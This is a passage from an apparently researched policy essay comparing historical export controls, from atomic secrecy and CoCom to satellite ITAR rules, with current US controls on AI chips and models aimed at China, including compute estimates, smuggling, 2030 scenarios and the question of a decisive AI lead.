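The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for the most serious breaches. The United States and Britain had bought up the high-grade uranium ore they could find outside American territory, and Western governments restricted sales of equipment for processing it.

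The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb. German scientists helped to refine the uranium. The Americans had also shown the world that a bomb would work, so no secrecy law could hide that.

The restrictions unexpectedly misled the people who imposed them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that American analysts thought a lack of good ore and equipment would hold the Soviet program back. They estimated that the first test would most likely come in mid-1953, and repeated that estimate five days before the test took place. A source in East Germany had told them that a chemical plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made three to five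 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts gave more weight to prewar geological surveys, which showed too little uranium for such a program. But Soviet engineers were by then using poor ore from the Urals.

Britain got the bomb after the Soviet Union did. British scientists had helped build the American bomb under wartime agreements that most members of Congress knew nothing about when they passed the 1946 act. Cut off from the results, Britain decided in 1947 to build its own and tested it in 1952. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes the two countries' programs as separate and parallel until they agreed in July 1958 to exchange information again. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Roitto (2015) finds that the Americans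 seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against the British to strengthen their own postwar position. President Eisenhower thought the 1946 act had been a mistake, and according to the historian John Baylis, British officials recalled that many American scientists, officials and politicians agreed. One point in the act's defense is that Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British team, but he had passed on the design before Congress acted, so cutting off Britain couldn't undo that leak.

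### The offer to give up the monopoly

While Congress was writing its secrecy law, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. An American committee proposed an international authority that would own or manage the materials and plants needed to make bombs. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a provision that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

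Each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. The United States would dispose of its bombs only in stages, as inspection and control took effect. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons before anyone discussed inspection, and it refused to give up its veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed "a debate in name only". In the final vote of the UN's atomic energy commission, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the result meaningless.

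A more generous offer might have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's archive, notes that he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own.

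### Sharing nuclear technology on conditions

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy if they promised not to make weapons with it. Congress rewrote the 1946 act the following year to allow this and to let American companies build reactors. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect civilian plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work toward disarmament.

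Sharing peaceful nuclear technology turned a secret into a benefit reserved for members, so other countries joined willingly. But it also spread know-how. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian reactor that ran with American heavy water. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that peaceful nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek weapons later.

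*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to competition among sellers. When many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another and demand fewer safeguards. Great powers can limit this competition by getting the sellers to act together, which is easiest when there is one great power and hardest when there are several hostile ones. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, agreed on common rules.

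| Period | Great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, mostly hostile | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, cooperating on nuclear exports | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (and South Africa gave its weapons up) | 0.4 |

The counts fit Gheorghe's theory, but there are only ten of them, and she assumes that countries want the bomb and doesn't try to explain how strongly. Fewer countries may have wanted it after 1970, either because of American promises to defend them or because the treaty meant that building one would do more harm to their diplomatic relations. Still, the restrictions plainly worked better once Washington and Moscow both enforced them.

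The reliability of American supply also mattered. Most Western reactors ran on uranium that the United States had enriched. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, and in 1978 Congress required the government to renegotiate existing agreements on stricter terms. European governments had already begun building their own enrichment plants, and these changes gave them good reason to continue.

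### CoCom and Soviet computers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It had no treaty and couldn't punish anyone. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods that they wouldn't sell to communist countries, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block.

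The standard history is *Economic Containment* (1992) by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. He separates a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of direct military use, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the enemy's whole economy. The allies accepted a strategic embargo throughout CoCom's existence. They went along with something close to economic warfare only around the time of the Korean War, and they cut the lists of restricted goods sharply in 1954. Under a 1951 American law, countries that sold forbidden goods risked losing aid, but no president cut it off. In Mastanduno's account, Washington led best when it could show a military reason for restricting each item and followed the rules itself. By the late 1970s it was asking for more exceptions than any other member, which weakened its authority.

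Soviet computing fell far behind. In the late 1960s Moscow decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first copies went into production around 1972, after IBM had moved on to a newer family. Soviet buyers also obtained original machines. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an advanced American computer that a smuggler had routed through South Africa.

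CoCom probably made a large gap somewhat larger, though it is hard to say how much of the lag it caused. The embargo was strictest in the early 1950s, when Soviet engineers were building some of the fastest computers in Europe. They fell furthest behind later, as the embargo was loosening, because computers had come to depend on chips that factories had to produce cheaply and reliably by the million. Soviet planners rewarded factories for output more than quality, and the ministries that made components worked badly with those that made computers. In 1985 the CIA estimated that Western technology, much of it stolen, had helped Moscow cut the gap in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The agency was arguing for tighter controls at the time, but its estimate suggests that access to Western equipment mattered.

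The worst disputes came when Washington went beyond what the allies had agreed to. In June 1982 it barred foreign companies that used American technology from supplying a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to fulfill their contracts anyway, and President Reagan dropped the sanctions in November. In 1987 it emerged that a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machines for milling submarine propellers, with control equipment from a Norwegian company. Members of Congress responded by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, although Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

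Even so, CoCom outlasted all of these quarrels. Its members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had gone.

### Commercial satellites as weapons

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after takeoff, and American engineers helped investigate the cause. Congress feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. It placed all satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons, from March 1999. Companies then needed a license even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. A single American part could bring an entire European satellite under the regulations, and the United States did not license such exports to China.

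CoCom had held together because nearly every capable supplier belonged to it. European satellite makers had no similar obligation to follow the American rules, which they had reason to welcome. The French company Alcatel designed "ITAR-free" satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005. In 2004, the European Space Agency started a program to develop European versions of components it had been buying from the United States.

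People still dispute how much business American companies lost. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to about 42% in the years after the change. In another widely quoted comparison, it fell from 83% to 50%. These figures depend heavily on which years and satellites they include. The world ordered only about 20 large commercial communications satellites a year, so a single order could move the American share by about five percentage points. The telecommunications bust of 2000 and the growth of European manufacturers would have changed the American share anyway.

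Estimates of the money lost differ just as much. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies blamed the rules for about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, which was lobbying for a change in the law, later put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. The survey is the better evidence of direct losses, though companies couldn't report sales lost to customers who never contacted them.

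The rules achieved part of their purpose. China lost most of its Western launch business, because few large satellites had no American parts. But it kept developing rockets, and by 2008 it had built and launched communications satellites for Nigeria and Venezuela. Europe also found it harder to do without American parts than it had hoped. In 2013 an American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million for selling controlled components as uncontrolled ones. Some had gone into the ITAR-free satellites, and their manufacturer discontinued the line. By then Congress had allowed the government to move most commercial satellites back to ordinary export rules. The government did so in 2014, while keeping the ban on China.

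### When restriction held

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the results. It separates the early atomic monopoly from the nuclear controls after 1974 because the two worked so differently.

| Case | Where the knowledge was | Suppliers outside the leader | Did partners agree? | Pace of change | Rival's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Skilled workers, later tools and drawings | Few at first, then many | No partners involved | Moderate | Rising |
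| Atomic bomb, 1946–1949 | Scientists and huge plants | None | No, Britain objected | Fast | High |
| Nuclear exports after 1974 | Plants and materials | Several, mostly coordinated | Yes, with the Soviet Union | Slow | Low in most countries |
| Computers, 1950–1994 | Factories and their staff | Several, mostly in CoCom | On military goods | Very fast | Good science, poor mass production |
| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Companies and components | Strong ones in Europe | No | Moderate | Rising |

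Agreement among suppliers seems to matter most. Restrictions held up best under CoCom and the nuclear export rules, where most of the countries that could have supplied the technology had agreed not to. They did worst commercially with satellites, where other suppliers had made no such agreement. But the American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended in four years even though there was no other supplier, because the Soviet Union had the excellent scientists, spy and unlimited money it needed to build its own.

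Technology is also easier to keep at home when the knowledge is spread across a factory. Slater could carry what he needed in his head, but a Soviet official with a stolen computer still couldn't produce reliable chips by the million. The effect of the pace of change is less certain. A stolen computer soon goes out of date, which favors the leader as long as the leader keeps improving. If the technology stands still, the rival needs to catch up only once.

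These are judgments about a handful of cases, and five features can combine in far more ways than there are cases, so other explanations would fit the table too. It is also easy to choose cases by how they ended. Historians tell Slater's story because he succeeded, and critics of export controls often cite satellites. Secrets that were kept attract less attention. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so well that nobody now knows what was in it. Western companies have kept enough of their knowledge of how to make jet engines to themselves that China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with imported engines.

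The timing of bans can also distort the comparison. Governments usually impose them when they are already worried about a capable rival, and such rivals tend to catch up with or without a ban. Bans will therefore often precede the loss of a lead, even if they slow it down. A fair test would compare restricted technologies with similar ones that the leader left unrestricted, and nobody has done this for a large sample.

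### Chips compared with the earlier cases

AI chips most resemble the computers that CoCom controlled, because the knowledge is in factories, the technology changes fast, and a few allied countries make almost everything that matters. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's article, contrasts the thousands of parts in chipmaking equipment, many from third countries, with the simplicity of a spinning jenny. Smuggling would also raise costs more than in the British case. Woodward and Rogoyski report that processors account for half to two thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, so a smuggling premium of 50% would raise that cost by 25% to 33%, compared with 2.5% for cloth.

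China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was under CoCom. It is far better at mass production, and it has minerals and a home market that the allies don't want to lose access to. Washington also no longer has a committee in which a single member can block a sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, leaves each licensing decision to national governments and includes Russia. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the chip controls the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime, but notes that they rely on the cooperation of allied suppliers.

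Other writers compare chips with nuclear materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a weapon's yield, so governments should track and restrict both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that monitoring chips is feasible largely because so few places can make them. Both are right that a scarce physical input is easier to control than an idea. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, and no such minimum is known for the compute an AI needs. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same performance would need an eighth as much after two years. The proposed agreement would restrict some research for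 this reason.

The nuclear export rules of the 1970s also worked because the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, helped enforce them. Today's chip controls are aimed at the main rival, China. They would be more like the nuclear rules if Washington and Beijing agreed to keep certain abilities from everyone else.

### Models compared with the earlier cases

Open-weight models are closer to encryption software, which the United States treated as a weapon for export purposes in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how encryption methods spread through academic papers and free software until Washington gave up most of the controls by 2000. Anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, and the same is true of a model's published parameters.

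A closed model is different from anything in the older cases. CoCom controlled machines and blueprints, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, while the order against Anthropic in June 2026 controlled access to a running service. A service can't be dismantled and smuggled out labelled as chaff cutters, as machines were. The satellite case is the closest precedent for the effect on customers, because a foreign business that loses access can look for another supplier, and Chinese models are only months behind.

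Most of the knowledge of how to build a frontier model is in people's heads, as knowledge of spinning was in 1789. American export law already treats telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Britain only had to keep its own mechanics from leaving, but American laboratories also depend on attracting foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and more bans like it could discourage others from coming.

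## Whether export controls preserve the present lead

American controls on AI chips are only four years old, so nobody yet knows their long-term effect. The size of the lead they are meant to protect depends greatly on the measure used. In 2026 the United States had roughly six times as much AI computing power as China, and Nvidia was producing about 25 times as much new computing power as Huawei. Yet the best Chinese models were usually only months behind American ones.

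### Installed computing power

Researchers compare chips of different speeds by converting them to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, though the total could be as low as 1.8 million or as high as 4.8 million. It counts legal purchases, domestic production, smuggled chips and processors that Chinese companies rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen this result, estimated about 2.8 million based on how much computing China's AI industry needs.

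Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If the United States held the same share of that total as of the compute added since 2022, 72%, it had about 16 million, nearly six times as much as China. Given the uncertainty about China's total alone, the US total could be three to nine times China's.

China looks weaker in counts that exclude smuggled chips or chips its companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 went to China. That estimate counts chips by location, including those China made itself but not those its companies rent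 in other countries.

### Chip manufacturing

The gap in manufacturing is much wider. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, from September 2026, projects that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far faster, so its projected output is 23 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei's is 880,000, less than 4% as much.

Part of the difference comes from how small the factories can make transistors, the switches that do a chip's calculations. The controls keep China's SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

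Yield, the share of chips that work, is another problem. A single flaw can ruin a piece of silicon, so larger pieces fail more often. If a factory leaves an average of one flaw in every five square centimeters, about 26% of 665-square-millimeter pieces will have none, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimeter pieces. Huawei's main AI chips used roughly the larger size in 2025 and the smaller in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to improve its yield.

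Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make enough processor silicon for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 if yields are poor and it devotes a quarter of its most advanced capacity to them. With a 50% yield and half of that capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. But each chip also needs memory, which is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Huawei is making up the difference with slower memory, old stocks from South Korea and smuggled parts. If it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

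China is catching up faster in the equipment that chip factories use. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market, according to Goujon and colleagues. But since mid-2024 the five largest foreign suppliers' sales there have fallen by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese suppliers' sales have grown by 36%. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese suppliers would sell as much there as foreign ones in a little over three years. They would still have no substitute for ASML's best lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect one before 2030.

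### Months behind in models

Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months since 2023. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI on an index of model ability that Goujon and colleagues reproduce. The gap may soon grow. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

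These three measures can all be accurate. Huawei's output understates what China can use, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Compute overstates the lead in models, because a developer that waits can do more with the same number of chips.

By a rough calculation, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present results by waiting only about a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the calculation assumes that every developer's compute grows at that rate. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together, the two gains let a developer do about seven times as much each year. If the leader has *g* times as much compute as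 another country, that country's lag in months is 12 × ln *g* / ln 7.

The formula assumes that both countries learn the better methods at the same time and use the same share of their compute for training. Distillation would shorten the lag further, while secret methods would lengthen it.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to limit advanced AI, not semiconductors. If so, the lag in models is the most important of the three measures, and it is also the one where the American lead is smallest. But test scores don't measure how many people a country can serve. Epoch AI reported in October that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Cheap and open-weight models explain some of that difference, and a shortage of chips to run them probably explains some of the rest.

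### Shortages and substitutes in China

Chinese developers blame a lack of compute for trailing American ones. Goujon and colleagues report that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time. Chinese models used tens of billions, and he said Chinese companies were "far from being able to train" anything so large. He also attributed the talent gap to compute, saying that researchers learn by running experiments and prefer to work where they can run more. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another developer, had made similar complaints in January. Because Liang was speaking to investors, he had reason to say that money for chips would solve his problems, but also reason not to exaggerate how far behind he was.

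DeepSeek's experience with Chinese chips supports him. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still answered most user requests on Western hardware.

The shortage has also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Moonshot AI reported a new design that made training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra compute. But it published the method, so American developers, who have more chips, can use it too. Such innovations help China but don't necessarily narrow its gap with the United States.

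There is little systematic research on how the chip controls have affected Chinese innovation. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), by the economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, uses patents to study the wider separation of American and Chinese technology. In fields where the two countries drew apart, Chinese companies produced more patents but became less productive and less valuable. That would fit a country working hard to reinvent what it used to buy. But the data mostly predate the 2022 controls, and the correlation doesn't prove that the separation caused either result.

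US export controls explain only part of China's chip shortage. By May 2026 the US government had approved the export of almost 880,000 chips to companies with Chinese ties. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s had reached mainland China by November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if most of the approved chips were H200s, delivering them all would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, which is probably a large part of why so few arrived.

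### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls have kept out fewer chips than the rules suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate draws on two methods. One took the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations, adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by how much each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

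The range for smuggled chips is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find about a quarter of it. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, could document only 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, but it had a narrow window of official records and counted only chips that the documents named.

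Trade statistics suggest that the larger estimates are closer to the truth. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find in *No Red Flags* that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They conclude that China holds export-restricted Nvidia chips that would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

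Renting is even harder to measure because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimates that between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents are available to Chinese companies. The top of that range is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a likely value. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

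If he is right, China ended up with about twice the compute it would have had if the controls before November 2026 had worked as intended. The new rule on remote access quickly affected suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

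### Costs to American companies

American Action Forum warns that the controls raise companies' costs and could reduce their market share, but gives no figures. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, is the best study so far. American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost a combined $130 billion or so in market value, and their profitability and employment fell. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

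Nvidia's research spending grew under export controls, though critics had feared that losing China would leave American chip designers with less money for research. It rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion in the two years to January 2025, during a boom that raised the company's annual revenue from $27 billion to $130 billion. Nvidia would presumably have earned even more with full access to China, and it wrote off $4.5 billion after the US government blocked its H20 chip in April 2025. The critics' argument is stronger for toolmakers, whose sales in China are falling while their Chinese competitors use their growing revenue to pay for better products.

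### Two policies through 2030

Rhodium Group published two scenarios on December 2, 2026. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales. In both scenarios, the outcome in 2030 depends on how well China expands its own chip production.

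The table gives American compute as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese companies. The months in brackets come from the rough formula above, not from Rhodium Group.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (12 months) | 5x (10 months) | 3x (7 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (15 months) | 17x (17 months) | 5x (10 months) |

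Strict enforcement widens the 2030 gap most if Chinese factories do badly, raising it from 5x to 17x. If the factories do well, enforcement raises the gap only from 3x to 5x.

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls think strict enforcement would help Chinese chip factories improve, because Chinese companies would have to buy from them. If they are right, strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and a transactional policy leads to weak production, so the gap in 2030 is 5x either way. The United States would have given up the sales for a lead that was wider only in the years before 2030.

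That is probably too pessimistic about controls. Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency both when Washington allowed chip sales and when it blocked them, so American policy may not change its effort very much. Chinese factories are also short of machines and memory, and greater demand can't quickly fix those shortages. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, Chinese analysts said tighter controls could restrict access to advanced computing while speeding the shift to domestic chips. Both effects can happen, with the restriction coming first.

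The totals also don't show who controls the compute. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent much of theirs from American companies, and Washington could cut it off. The same 5x gap would therefore give the United States more power than if China made its own chips, at least until China built a replacement for the rented compute.

Selling chips outright could shrink the lead faster. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips. Approving exports of the B30A, a scaled-down version of one of Nvidia's leading chips, would reduce that ratio to less than four. These figures cover only one year's additions, so they vary much more than Rhodium Group's totals for all installed computing power.

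Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome lies between its two scenarios. The difference between them also matters less for models than the multiples suggest, because under the rough formula 3x gives a lead of seven months and 17x gives a lead of seventeen. How much the extra ten months matter depends on how much AI can contribute to its own development.

### Would a lead of months be decisive?

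Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have long used AI to write code and tune chips. Rhodium Group calls self-improvement "full" only when models build their successors without human help, which it says is not yet possible but may be near.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the first country to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would "gain a decisive strategic advantage", so export controls were needed immediately. The company has since argued for limits on how fast developers advance. Rhodium Group points out that the two positions are consistent, because the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Huang, who runs Nvidia, does not expect AI to bring such a turning point. Both companies have something to gain, since tight controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and loose ones give Nvidia more customers.

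Faster research doesn't by itself stop a follower from catching up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and normally makes one unit of progress a month. AI then makes its research ten times as fast. After six months at that speed, it is 60 units ahead, or five years of ordinary progress. But if the follower has the same compute, it speeds up in the same way six months after the leader did, and so remains six months behind.

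With a smaller supply of compute, the lag itself would grow. When AI does the research, compute limits both how many researchers a country has, since each is a running copy of a model, and how many experiments they can carry out. A country with a seventh of the compute would have fewer of both and would take longer over each step. In earlier technologies, a follower could make up for poor equipment with skilled people. The leader also gained less from experience as its technology matured, as in the model of Brezis and colleagues, whereas in AI research each gain would make the next one easier.

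Even then, the leader would have to use its lead before the follower caught up. Cybersecurity already shows this on a small scale. Goujon and colleagues quote Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, who said Mythos had put China under "one-way transparency", because Americans could find flaws in Chinese systems that the Chinese couldn't yet see. That advantage lasts only until China has a similar model and fixes the flaws. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to do something in those months that the follower couldn't undo, such as disabling the follower's data centers, and few partners would want to live under a country that did that.

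The laboratories' own measurements differ on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but hadn't significantly sped up the laboratory's progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

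Anthropic's and Google's figures conflict less than they seem to. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. So research at a laboratory could speed up only a little for years and then a great deal within months. How fast Anthropic's figure rose is better evidence for the decisive view than how high it is. But the last few percent of the work may be the hardest to automate, and experiments would still have to wait for chips.

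Whether export controls preserve the lead depends partly on when AI starts to automate most research. China's shortage of memory is worst now and should ease by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. If AI starts to automate most research before the shortage eases, controls will have held China back when it mattered most. If that takes until the late 2030s, Chinese factories will have had a decade to improve in a protected market.

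The evidence favors keeping controls tight for the next two or three years. Delaying China has some value even if AI self-improvement turns out to be gradual, and Beijing is pursuing self-reliance with or without the controls. But chip controls can't protect the lead from developers that distill or steal the leading model, because they don't need to repeat the research behind it.

### Partners under a decisive lead

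A decisive lead would give the United States more means to support an open order. In the earlier example of an emergency lending fund, the leader stopped paying when its share of the combined economy fell from 40% to 25%. If AI restored that share to 40%, the leader would pay again. A country with a decisive lead could also let its partners grow richer without fearing them.

A government that believed its lead was permanent, however, would have less reason to treat its partners well. It would lose the motive that Ikenberry described for accepting limits on its power, because it would not expect to need the rules' protection later. Its partners would also have no comparable alternative. In the example used for Clayton and colleagues' model, Washington could demand 30 from a company that earned 100 with American technology and 70 without it. If an unmatched AI lead cut the 70 to 40, Washington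 could demand 60. Other countries might still follow the rules as closely as before, even though they would be paying for an order that no longer benefited them.

Even a country with self-improving AI would need other countries' factories for at least some years. If AI designed a better chip, making it would still require Dutch machines, Taiwanese plants, South Korean memory and minerals that China refines. Goujon and colleagues argue that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. AI might eventually help the United States replace these suppliers, but building plants and training their staff takes years.

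Washington may strain these partnerships before anyone has a decisive lead. The MATCH Act, a bill Congress was considering for its year-end defense legislation, would make the Netherlands and Japan stop servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China. Without spare parts and maintenance, the machines would gradually fail, so the bill could slow Chinese production more than another limit on chip sales would. It would also force two allies to give up business and risk Chinese retaliation for an American goal. If AI self-improvement proves gradual, the United States will need their cooperation for decades.

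## Whether allies or China could supply the same goods

Duncan Snidal argued that a few states can take over providing a public good from a single leader if their combined benefit exceeds the cost. In AI, the size of the group needed varies widely by good. One rich country could pay for a public library of safety tests, but keeping a dangerous model out of circulation requires the cooperation of everyone able to build one.

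The United States leads Pax Silica, the largest group so far. Medium-sized countries have started smaller projects without the United States, and China gives away AI models that people around the world already use.

### Pax Silica, from Washington to San Francisco

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists seven original signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing and joined later.

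Pax Silica had 25 signatories by November 2026, according to Le's (2026) *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*. Taiwan takes part without signing. India wasn't in the initial group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but had joined by June. Critics cited the absence of Canada and Mexico as a sign of inconsistent membership, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

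At a summit in June 2026, the State Department announced $50 million in aid, a system to speed up AI-related cargo and a training program with Stanford University (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). Thirty-five countries backed a looser declaration in favor of growth-friendly AI policy (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

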